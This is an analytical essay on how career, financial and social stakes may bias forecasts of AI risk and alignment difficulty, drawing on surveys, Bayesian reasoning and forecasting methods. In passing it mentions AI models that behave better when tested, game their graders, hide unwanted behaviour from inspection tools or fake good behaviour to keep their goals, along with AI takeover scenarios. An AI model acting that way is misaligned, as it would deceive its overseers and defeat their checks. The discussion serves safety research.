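When the Forecasting Research Institute published the tournament's scores, it was also preparing a longitudinal panel in which experts forecast AI progress repeatedly. Because a panel follows the same people, researchers can separate changes of mind from changes in who belongs to the field, if not too many people drop out. They could also check whether members' forecasts changed before or after they switched jobs.

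More of the tournament's own questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he hasn't, the two groups' Brier scores will be nearly the same, at 0.008 for the experts and 0.0001 for the superforecasters. Both groups will have scored badly if he has, at 0.83 and 0.98.

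## Alignment researchers' forecasts of how hard alignment is

The tournament's AI experts weren't necessarily safety researchers, and its organisers asked them about extinction, which depends on much more than how hard alignment is. In surveys of alignment researchers, answers range from about 2% to 98%. Critics have attributed these answers to several biases, some of which would make the figures too high and others too low.

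### From steam engines to P vs. NP

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger uses a scale of how hard alignment might be, drawn by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. At the easy end, alignment is trivial or no harder than the steam engine. Researchers would only have to notice bad behaviour and train it away, which Hubinger expects them to manage. At the Apollo level, alignment would take an effort like the Moon landings. The P vs. NP level is harder still, and is named after a famous unsolved question in theoretical computer science that no amount of funding is guaranteed to answer. Hubinger thinks the Apollo level is still very possible. He is somewhat sceptical that alignment is as hard as P vs. NP, though he says it could come close.

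Hubinger's main reason is that researchers haven't reached the hard parts yet. People can still check what models do by reading a record of their work. The misaligned models found so far have been easy to catch because they wrote out their bad reasoning where people could read it. And companies have done little training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business for profit, which he thinks would reward a model for gathering money and power.

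In early 2024 he estimated the chances of three ways in which training could go catastrophically wrong. He gave 5–10% to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, 10–15% to later training that brings out a misaligned persona, and 20–25% to training on long tasks. Two years later he cut the first figure to 1–5%. If the other two haven't changed and all three are independent, the chance that at least one goes wrong fell only from 32–43% to 29–39%. Most of his worry was about training on long tasks, a risk that nobody had been able to test.

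Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, goes further than the P vs. NP comparison and argues that nobody can solve alignment in general. He cites proofs that no procedure can check every sufficiently powerful program against a requirement in every situation. These are worst-case results, and he accepts that engineers can achieve narrow goals under restricted conditions. Nobody ever proved that steam engines were safe in every situation, so he and Hubinger may disagree more about what counts as a solution than about AI systems themselves.

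### Showing that something will not happen

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) calls alignment an "evidence-of-absence problem". Alignment researchers have to show that a system won't do something, even when somebody tries to make it, while most AI researchers show that a system can do something.

It takes many tests to show that an AI system rarely fails. If a system fails in a share p of situations, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.1%, testers need about 3,000 tests without a failure, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. To be equally confident that p is below one in a million, they need about three million. The tests must also resemble real use, which they won't if the system recognises a test and behaves better during it. Researchers also can't test a system that doesn't exist yet.

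Other researchers could at least check the claims that alignment papers make now. Navaie looked at ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result, though nine discussed their own limitations. One person judged every paper in this pilot, and with so few papers the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%.

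In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment lacks a safe way to do this. If an assessment is overly optimistic, a company may release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. An overly pessimistic assessment could also go uncorrected for a long time, because if nobody builds a system, nobody learns that it would have been safe. In the earlier model of belief with a stake, the chance that anyone checks these forecasts is close to zero, so even a small stake could shift them a lot.

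Bowkis and colleagues also mention that a company might base a safety assessment partly on surveys of its own research staff. A distorted staff forecast could then affect whether the company releases a model.

### What the surveys found

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger surveyed about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and got 44 replies (*“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, 2021). He asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity hadn't done enough technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. He also asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%.

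In 2020 Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked a similar group about any existential catastrophe due to AI. That is broader than either of the events Bensinger asked about, so the answers should have been higher, but the median was 10%. Bensinger works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and so did five of the 27 respondents who told him their employer, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey. Respondents to the 2020 survey also picked from a list with fourteen probabilities below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal.

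The newest figures come from a February 2026 survey of people invited to a summit on existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

| Survey | Replies | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | 44 | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what was intended | 30% | 40% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2020 | 75 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% | 23% |
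| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

None of these surveys asked people to place alignment on Olah's scale, and we can't infer where they would put it from the probability they give to catastrophe. Two people who both put that probability at 28% could still place alignment at different points on the scale.

| | Steam engine | Apollo | P vs. NP |
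|---|---|---|---|
| Dana: chance of this difficulty | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Dana: chance of disaster if so | 5% | 40% | 95% |
| Eli: chance of this difficulty | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Eli: chance of disaster if so | 20% | 50% | 95% |

Eli thinks the problem is probably easy but doesn't trust companies to solve even an easy problem in time. Dana trusts them more but thinks the problem is harder. Some of Bensinger's respondents reasoned like Eli. One gave 20% for the first question and 90% for the second, because technical research seemed necessary but far from sufficient. Another feared that researchers would solve alignment but that whoever built the system would apply the solution badly or ignore it.

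*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey that came closer to asking about difficulty. It covered about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through the forum LessWrong. Most didn't think current research was on track to solve alignment, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop concluded that neglected approaches deserved more support. They had a stake in that conclusion because they work at AE Studio, a company that pursues such approaches, though they disclosed this interest and published the raw data.

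### Respondents who held back

After Bensinger published his results, one researcher described filling in the 2020 survey. The researcher had felt uneasy about giving high numbers, because they might make the community look weird, and had wondered about answering 65% where respected colleagues might say 10%. The researcher answered the survey honestly, but in two conversations with people who might find high numbers off-putting, had given uncharacteristically low ones and noticed only afterwards.

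Older members of the field may have had more to fear. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that for most of his time in the field, human extinction was taboo and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. Some people at AI companies still prefer not to give their names. Of the 1,134 who had signed a public statement by late July 2026, 267 had signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list posted as *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026).

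If unease lowers public estimates, anonymous ones should be higher. Bensinger's survey fits this prediction, since its results were higher than most estimates individuals had published. But three other anonymous surveys, including the one by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, gave lower figures than his, and the gap is large enough to hide any effect of anonymity.

### Misjudging colleagues

People who hold back their views can mislead their colleagues about what the field believes. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) tested how well experts know one another's views on a different subject. They asked 67 people how likely it was that computer systems capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040, and then what the median answer in their own group of experts would be. Participants could earn more by guessing the median accurately.

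| Group | Number | Actual median | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy | 18 | 50% | 32% |
| Digital minds research | 18 | 50.5% | 42% |
| Philosophy and other academic fields | 20 | 35% | 33% |
| Forecasting | 7 | 15% | 30% |

The AI experts' error of 18 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Caviola and Saad suggest that professional pressure may keep people from voicing such forecasts, so everyone underestimates how common they are. Alternatively, the survey may have attracted unusually confident people, in which case the guesses could have been about right for the whole field and wrong only for the respondents.

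Alignment researchers in Berg and colleagues' survey made the opposite mistake. Most didn't expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought the rest of the community did. They were good at predicting which research directions their colleagues favoured. Bensinger had also overestimated his colleagues' alarm. In 2017 he thought at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a disaster caused by unsolved technical problems above 10%. When he asked in 2021, 11 of 19 (58%) did, though some may have changed their minds in between.

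Bensinger noticed that respondents with high estimates wrote far more comments than the rest, so someone who learns the field's views from its forums will mostly read the pessimists, even if nobody exaggerates.

Misjudging the consensus matters if members adjust their stated forecasts towards it, as Ottaviani and Sørensen's cautious forecasters do. Suppose every expert believes 50%, thinks the others believe 32%, and reports the midpoint. They would all report 41%, so the field would seem to agree on a number that none of its members believes.

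### Jobs that depend on the danger

Alignment researchers are paid to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened, so some critics expect them to overestimate both the danger and the difficulty of alignment. If alignment turned out to be easy, product engineers would handle it, donors would move to other causes, and people who had spent ten years on the theory would have little to show for it. Alignment researchers also choose which experiments to run, interpret the results, and supply the estimates that donors use to decide how much money the field needs. If these critics are right, the bias should be worst at charities that depend on donors who already worry about AI, and weaker among tenured professors, who keep their jobs either way.

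Scientific American interviewed critics of the AI Impacts survey who had similar suspicions about its funders. Critics can also quote Hubinger, who recommends building deliberately misaligned models for study, partly because this work is "critical for producing the evidence that the hard problems are real" and so for persuading the world to invest. People who set out to produce evidence for one answer are more likely to find it. But Hubinger states this aim openly, and other researchers can repeat the experiments.

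Forecasts do seem to vary by employer. In Bensinger's survey, respondents from MIRI averaged 80% on the second question, and those from OpenAI about 21%. MIRI depends on people who think AI is very dangerous, so the critics would expect this gap. But only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, and the same gap would appear if people who already agreed with MIRI were more likely to join it, as they were.

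The summit attendees' answers are some evidence against this. They leaned very slightly towards spending less on the danger of misaligned AI taking over (−0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2). When they picked the areas that most needed more money or staff, technical safety research came tenth out of fourteen. They also broadly agreed that the field was short of talent rather than funding. People who shaped their views to win grants for alignment would be unlikely to answer this way. However, many attendees work on policy or other risks, and the areas they ranked highest were advocacy and policy, so some may have been favouring their own work.

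Safety researchers can fairly reply that their field used to be a poor way to make money. By one estimate from the early 2020s, about 150 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, up from about five a decade earlier. Krueger took up the subject when doing so could hurt a career. People who entered the field then were presumably worried about AI before anyone paid them to work on it.

Joining the field out of conviction doesn't protect researchers from motivated reasoning later. Someone who joined in 2012 may now have a salary, a staff and a reputation to keep. We also can't infer much about recent recruits from why early members joined. Only about 40% of the researchers who answered Berg and colleagues' 2024 survey had been involved for two years or more.

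### Pay and shares at AI companies

Researchers inside AI companies have reasons to make the opposite mistake and underestimate the difficulty. Their salaries and shares are worth more if the company can keep selling more capable models. If they decided that alignment was as hard as P vs. NP, they would also have to admit that they were helping to build something nobody could control. It is more comfortable to believe that the problem needs their work and that they can solve it. If this account is right, we would expect researchers with many shares to be especially prone to underestimating the difficulty, and those who can't believe the problem is solvable to leave.

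Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reports that Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He said people at Anthropic understood the danger but thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Coxon wasn't an alignment researcher, but if alignment researchers leave for the same reason, the average forecast among those who stay will become more hopeful.

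Hubinger, who stayed, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. He would not have written this if he only wanted to protect the share price.

But he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, and a researcher who wants to justify staying needs to believe something like that more than he needs to believe AI is safe. A person can consider the work extremely dangerous and still feel comfortable doing it if they think somebody worse would do it otherwise. Company researchers' interests may therefore affect their forecasts of difficulty less than their forecasts of what would happen without their employer, which none of the surveys covered.

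The financial stakes have changed since then. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026, as the Associated Press reported, so employees with shares can now look up what they are worth every day. Hubinger's estimate came two months before the listing, so it gives a baseline. If company researchers' estimates fall over the next year while independent researchers' estimates stay where they are, it will be harder to blame the evidence, which both groups can mostly see. (Company staff do see some results early, so the comparison won't be perfect.)

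Companies sometimes act on safety worries at their own expense. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model after internal safety tests. The decision presumably cost OpenAI sales, so it is better evidence that the company takes safety seriously than a statement would be. It suggests that testers could report bad news and that managers would act on it.

A company's decision to hold back a model is weak evidence that its staff forecast alignment difficulty accurately. Testers can measure an existing model's faults, and a stake in the outcome distorts judgment least when the evidence is that direct. A model that misbehaves is also a bad product, so the company may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold it back. Outsiders also hear about the model that was held back, but not about close decisions to release one.

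### Prestige for pessimists

Alignment researchers could also be accused of forecasting the worst because their community respects them for it, which follows from Seth Herd's point about people who take pride in facing doom. Pessimists also run little risk of embarrassment, since no successful superintelligence is about to prove them wrong. If this is right, people whose standing depends on the community's forums should give the highest estimates of difficulty, and they should sound gloomier there than they do in private.

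Berg and colleagues' finding about timelines partly fits this. If alarming forecasts win attention, members will hear them more often than their colleagues believe them, and will overestimate how alarmed the others are, as they did. The accounts of unease point the other way, because that researcher expected to lose respect for giving high numbers. Both could be true of the same person, who might give higher estimates to friends and lower ones to a minister. Finding out would require recording one researcher's estimates for several audiences, as Malmendier and Shanthikumar did with stock analysts.

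The effect of temperament on these forecasts is hard to separate from the effect of prestige. Berg and colleagues also gave their respondents personality tests, and alignment researchers scored well above the general population on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. An anxious person may give a high estimate of alignment's difficulty without expecting to be admired for it.

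### Too close to the problem

Some optimists suggest that alignment researchers overestimate the problem's difficulty because they work so closely on it, not because of their interests. They spend every day on the part they can't yet solve, which feels as hopeless one year before a breakthrough as fifty years before. Wilbur Wright reportedly thought powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. If working closely on a problem has this effect, technical researchers should think alignment is harder than strategists do, and both should think it is harder than well-informed people who only read about it.

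The few relevant numbers are inconclusive. In Bensinger's survey, ten of the 15 technical researchers at the five organisations answered his first question with a probability above 10%, compared with one of the other four, but four people are too few to support a conclusion.

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, polled a panel of 14 researchers and the wider community in 2026. According to CaML's *what is the alignment community thinking*, 84% of the community agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that inspect a model's internal workings. The panel was almost evenly split, making it less pessimistic than the community, which goes against the idea that the field's uncertain future distorts its members' forecasts. But the panel included a blogger and several animal welfare specialists,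 and few of its members work mainly on inspecting models.

The panel may have favoured its own subject. Some of its members focus on the danger of AI causing vast suffering, and on average the panel thought an extra dollar would do more good reducing that danger than reducing existential risk. The wider community thought the opposite. Respondents were also asked to spend less than five minutes on all the questions together, and one reader told CaML that he didn't trust such quick forecasts on such hard questions.

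Working closely on alignment may even make it look easier. Hubinger argues that researchers see only the easy version of the problem in present-day models, so someone who fixes a fault every week might expect to be able to fix the next one too. The trial investigators ran their own trials and were still far too optimistic about finishing on time.

### When the same motive fits both answers

One commenter on the gap between the tournament's experts and superforecasters complained that explanations from self-interest are too easy to vary. AI developers gain from playing down the danger, so self-interest could also explain the opposite result, and the same kind of explanation would work equally well for climate change or nuclear war. All four accusations against alignment researchers have this weakness.

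| Forecaster | Reason to put the difficulty too high | Reason to put it too low |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher at a charity | Donors fund unsolved problems | Donors don't fund hopeless ones |
| Researcher at an AI company | A hard problem protects the safety team's budget | Shares, and a wish to justify the work |
| Well-known pessimist | Admirers expect it | Governments may stop inviting someone who sounds extreme |
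| Researcher at the bench | Sees every failure | Sees every successful fix |

A critic who already knows a researcher's forecast can always find an incentive that explains it. Such accusations are useful only when they predict something in advance, such as whose estimates will shift after a stock listing or a change of job. No study seems to have compared alignment researchers' forecasts by employer, source of funding or financial stake. The closest is Bensinger's breakdown, which covers a few dozen people, many of whom didn't name their employer.

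Hubinger's shares also have no bearing on whether his argument about long tasks is sound. Anyone can examine whether companies will train models on such tasks, whether that training produces lasting goals, and whether a model with lasting goals would fake good behaviour to keep them. The shares matter more for his ">10%", because readers can't derive that number from the argument and have to trust his judgment. The surveys consist almost entirely of such numbers.

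### Christiano's three-year forecast

*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports a partly checkable forecast by Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI models from human feedback. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge, and that an ordinary person would have as much chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military.

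Paul Christiano put the risk of AI takeover over the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Over three years, he put it near 50% if AI companies don't take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail*). He also gave a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

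His stake changed at about the same time as his forecast. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of a catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term" and announced that he was joining OpenAI's nonprofit to reduce the risk. His estimate of the danger rose, the opposite of what we would expect if a new tie to a company makes people play down the danger. He gives the danger as his reason for joining, so the change of mind apparently came first. He has also called on the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, which goes against OpenAI's commercial interests.

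The first results are due in November 2027, but we may not learn much from them. Suppose a reader gives equal credence to Christiano and to a sceptic who puts the chance of a takeover in any one year at 0.1%. After a year without a takeover, the reader's credence in Christiano should still be 47%. The forecast of superintelligence is a better test. If the sceptic gave superintelligence a 2% chance and it hasn't arrived, credence in Christiano falls to 40%. Three years without a takeover would lower it to 33% on the takeover forecast alone, provided that the companies had continued their work regardless.

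Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, also makes the 50% forecast conditional on companies going ahead as fast as possible. But companies may pause, or governments may make them, and then the condition fails and nobody can score the forecast. People would need to agree on how much slowing breaks the condition, which would be easier now than in 2029.

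According to Patel, Christiano expects that better grading, and fixes for models that game their graders, will help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Researchers can check the prediction about the next few generations as the models come out. If the fixes stop working sooner than he expects, alignment is probably harder than he thought. If they keep working, researchers will learn less, because he and Hubinger both expect the easy part to go well.

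## How to correct or discount an insider's forecast

People who can't wait three years to see whether a forecast like Christiano's comes true can ask how likely the forecaster would have been to say the same thing if it were false.

### What a warning is worth

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a statement should change a listener's mind:

odds after hearing it = odds before × (chance of the statement if the danger is real) / (chance of the statement if it isn't)

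Suppose a listener thinks there is a 25% chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 3. The director of a charity that works on the danger then warns about it. The listener thinks the director would give the warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it weren't. The warning therefore multiplies the listener's odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability only to 27%.

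Suppose the warning comes instead from an engineer whose company would lose sales if people believed it. Engineers in that position seldom speak up, so the listener puts the probability of a warning at 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.05 if it isn't. The ratio is 6, so the odds rise from 1:3 to 6:3, and the listener's belief rises from 25% to 67%.

The director's silence would be more informative than a warning. The director stays silent with probability 0.1 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't, so silence would halve the odds of danger and lower the listener's belief to 14%. The engineer's silence would lower it only to 20%, because engineers mostly keep quiet in both cases.

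These probabilities are judgements, and it is best to settle them before anyone speaks, because a listener who dislikes a warning can otherwise decide afterwards that the speaker would have given it anyway. It is also easy to misjudge whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest. Hubinger's public estimate of the danger may have hurt the value of his shares, but it also supported the case for his team's budget. If the engineer would have warned with probability 0.25 even without a real danger, the warning raises the listener's estimate of the danger only to 29%.

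Hearing from more people helps less if they share a stake. Ten independent warnings like the director's would raise the listener's belief from 25% to 52%. But if ten directors depend on the same donors and would either all warn or all stay silent, their ten warnings are no stronger evidence than one.

### Opinions, arguments and data

In these examples, the listener has only the speaker's word. A stake makes the speaker's opinion less informative because the speaker is more likely to give it even if it is false. If the speaker publishes an argument or a dataset, other people can check it for mistakes, and whether they find any doesn't depend on who pays the speaker.

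In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that AI companies' claims about the danger of losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators not to lie, but could form their own view on the hard scientific questions and tell which investigators were competent and which were too friendly to the company.

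A stake can still affect which data people publish. Suppose a good safety method passes a certain test 80% of the time and a useless one passes 20% of the time. A single pass multiplies the odds that the method is good by 4. But if the laboratory ran the test five times and published one pass, the multiplier falls to about 1.5, because a useless method would pass at least once in five tests 67% of the time. Readers therefore need to know how many tests the laboratory ran as well as whether the published one is sound.

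Readers who discount only the people they distrust add a bias of their own. Suppose a charity privately puts the probability of an event at 30% but publishes 40%, while a company privately puts it at 20% but publishes 10%. The private and published figures both average 25%. A reader who corrects only the charity's figure gets an average of 20%, and one who corrects only the company's gets 30%, so either would have done better to leave both figures alone.

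### Allowing for who joined

A fellowship that trains alignment researchers would be a good place to record people's forecasts before they join the field. It could ask accepted and rejected applicants the same questions again a few years later. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should start out much alike, so if their forecasts later diverged, the cause would be either what members learn or what they stand to gain. Comparing all applicants' first answers with those of similar people who never applied would show how much the people who choose to apply already differ in their forecasts.

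Nobody seems to have done this for alignment, so there is no measured effect. Applicants might also write what they think the selectors want to read, so someone outside the fellowship should collect the answers and keep them sealed.

Weighting takes fewer resources but makes the average less precise. It would have lowered the average in Müller and Bostrom's survey by about a third. Suppose 80 safety researchers answer a survey with an average of 30%, and 20 other AI researchers answer with an average of 8%. If safety researchers make up a tenth of the people the survey was meant to cover, weighting lowers the overall average from about 26% to about 10%.

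After weighting, 20 people's answers determine most of the result. The 100 replies are equivalent to about 25 equally weighted ones, according to the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each person's weight. The weighted average also estimates what the average AI researcher thinks, which is a worse guide to the danger than the raw average if the safety researchers know more.

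### Reference-class forecasting

The British government has required a correction for optimism in large transport projects since 2004. Flyvbjerg helped design the correction using reference-class forecasting, which turns the outside view into a calculation.

The reference class for roads contained 172 completed projects. Cost overruns were at most 10% in 40% of the projects and at most 32% in 80%. Planners who want an 80% chance of staying within budget add 32% to their estimate, so a £100 million motorway gets a budget of £132 million. Planners who accept a 50% chance add 15%.

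Planners may add less only if they have evidence, beyond confidence in their own plan, that they estimate better than the planners of the earlier projects did.

The first recorded use of reference class forecasting was for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Reviewers from the engineering firm Ove Arup replaced the 25% with allowances based on cost overruns in past rail projects. They estimated that the line would need a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. They thought even these figures might be too low because the plan was at an early stage.

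The method can also use what an insider knows. Kahneman and Tversky proposed moving the insider's forecast towards the class average, and moving it further when such forecasts have been poor predictors of past outcomes. Suppose a team expects to finish in 4 years, similar teams took 10 years on average, and the correlation between past forecasts and outcomes is 0.3. If forecasts and outcomes vary about equally, the corrected forecast is 10 + 0.3 × (4 − 10), or 8.2 years. If the correlation were zero, the team's forecast would get no weight and the corrected forecast would be 10 years.

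Even a small prompt to take the outside view can make forecasts somewhat less optimistic. In an experiment that Flyvbjerg describes, new students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Students who first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores gave ratings that were 20% lower but still too high.

The method works best on honest mistakes. A city competing for rail funding has no reason to correct its forecast unless its rivals correct theirs. Flyvbjerg therefore wants independent reviewers to apply the method and penalties for people who keep producing misleading forecasts. He also concedes that contractors may spend a larger budget simply because it is there.

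### Considering the opposite and short-range questions

People can also correct their beliefs by looking for reasons they might be wrong. In the courtroom experiment, having participants list the weaknesses of their own case cut the gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses by more than three-quarters. In *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), people with strong views on the death penalty read studies of whether it deters murder. Most of their bias disappeared when they were told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite, but telling them to be fair and unbiased did little.

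Thinking of the other side's reasons works only if people take those reasons seriously. After an hour of debate, the competitive debaters could list more opposing arguments, but most of the gap in their beliefs about the facts remained. Thinking of opposing reasons also can't supply evidence that nobody has collected yet.

Questions that resolve within a year or two can supply some evidence for judging an insider's forecast, provided that they bear on the long-range dispute. To find the premises behind such disputes, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several AI language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and in 82% of the pairs the two conclusions were incompatible. The speakers disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what,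 and rarely about present facts.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. A forecaster can quite easily turn the disagreement about speed into questions that can be settled by a set date. Recovery is harder to test, although the consequences of small failures would give some guidance. Speakers also left about a third of their causal claims unstated, so someone has to write these down before anyone can test them.

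Koçak and colleagues analysed the arguments people made in public, which may not be the reasons for their beliefs. If the stated premises are only justifications, settling whether they are true will change few minds, though it could still help an onlooker. Expectations should also be modest because forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-range questions was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-range risk.

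### Getting people to say what they believe

Anonymous surveys let people give unpopular answers without personal consequences. It is unclear how anonymity affects alignment researchers' answers, because the anonymous surveys gave very different results. In a small field, respondents may also suspect that colleagues could identify them from their job and views.

Randomised response lets a survey estimate how many researchers privately think their own approach will fail, without identifying them. Each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 65% say "yes", about 50 points of that come from the coin. The other 15 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of them think their approach will fail. Nobody can tell whether any one "yes" came from the coin or was a truthful answer, but the margin of error is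 roughly double that of asking directly.

Neither method helps if respondents want the published average to be high. A researcher who hopes an alarming survey will bring the field more money has the same reason to exaggerate whether or not the answer is anonymous.

Paying for accuracy gives people a reason not to exaggerate, but somebody has to know the right answer in time to pay them. To get round this, *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes asking forecasters to predict the median forecast of a separate group with good track records, and paying them more the closer they get.

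They illustrate it with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each could answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same number, so they could all win by saying zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and everyone expects it to lead to the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

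The forecasting tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. In the experiment with members of the public, the typical person scored this way was 0.18 standard deviations more accurate than the typical unscored person, compared with 0.19 for people scored against the real outcomes. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes people thought possible, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against outcomes.

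Karger and colleagues also tried the method on questions that nobody could settle. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters each, with no contact between the teams, estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies would save. Their rankings agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83, but teams can agree because they have made the same mistake. The forecasters expected 280,000 COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. There were almost 379,000 in 2020, and 317,000 in 2021 by late September. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy. Several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders, though the orders studied were often less strict.

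Reciprocal scoring can reward insiders for leaving out most of what only they know. Suppose an insider believes 40% because of unpublished results and expects the panel to say 10%. If the insider cares three times as much about the prize as about stating the truth, the best answer is 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 10%, or 17.5%. Seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey after the COVID-19 exercise said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the differences were small on average.

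Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. Large teams won't help with results that a company keeps secret. Using insiders as the panel wouldn't help either, because everyone would be rewarded for repeating the field's usual figure.

*Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) extends the approach to other judgements that nobody can score directly, such as which explanations are insightful and which questions are worth asking.

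### Rival researchers and declared interests

Institutions can also change who produces the forecast. In psychotherapy, supporters of rival treatments could run a trial together. Each side would approve the version of its own treatment used in the trial, so neither could test its favourite against a weak version of the other. Both would agree on the measures and the analysis before seeing any results.

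How much this would help depends on how much allegiance distorts results, and the evidence on that is mixed. Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*, examined 50 studies that compared humanistic therapies, which emphasise empathy and the client's own experience, with other kinds. Most of the researchers had no allegiance to the humanistic side, and only about half of the humanistic treatments met the criteria for a genuine therapy. A mixed team should prevent both conditions.

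Yet allegiance was clearly linked to the results in only two of five comparisons, and the quality of the humanistic treatment was clearly linked to them in only one. The effect of allegiance on symptoms at the end of therapy could have been due to chance. At follow-up, humanistic therapy did relatively better where researchers weren't against it, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044).

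Mixed teams also don't correct for interests that the rivals share. A charity's researcher and a company's researcher may disagree about how hard alignment is, but both benefit if people think alignment matters. A team would also need someone from outside the field, but the adversarial collaboration on AI suggests that such a team may end up almost as divided as it began.

Disclosing interests is simpler and far more common, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked students to estimate the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance, using suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the estimates were high suggested about $20 if the students didn't know about this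 interest and about $24 if they did. Students who knew discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the higher suggestions, so their estimates averaged about $18, compared with $17 among those who didn't know.

Some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the students to discount their advice. Others may have felt that the students, once warned, could look after themselves. A student who knows what the adviser stands to gain still doesn't know how much to discount the advice. Professional readers who see many forecasts from the same person could learn this over time, especially if they can compare what that person tells donors and colleagues.

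### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside bodies can check insiders' claims if they can see the evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun working with access similar to that of employees. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that six evaluators are involved and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

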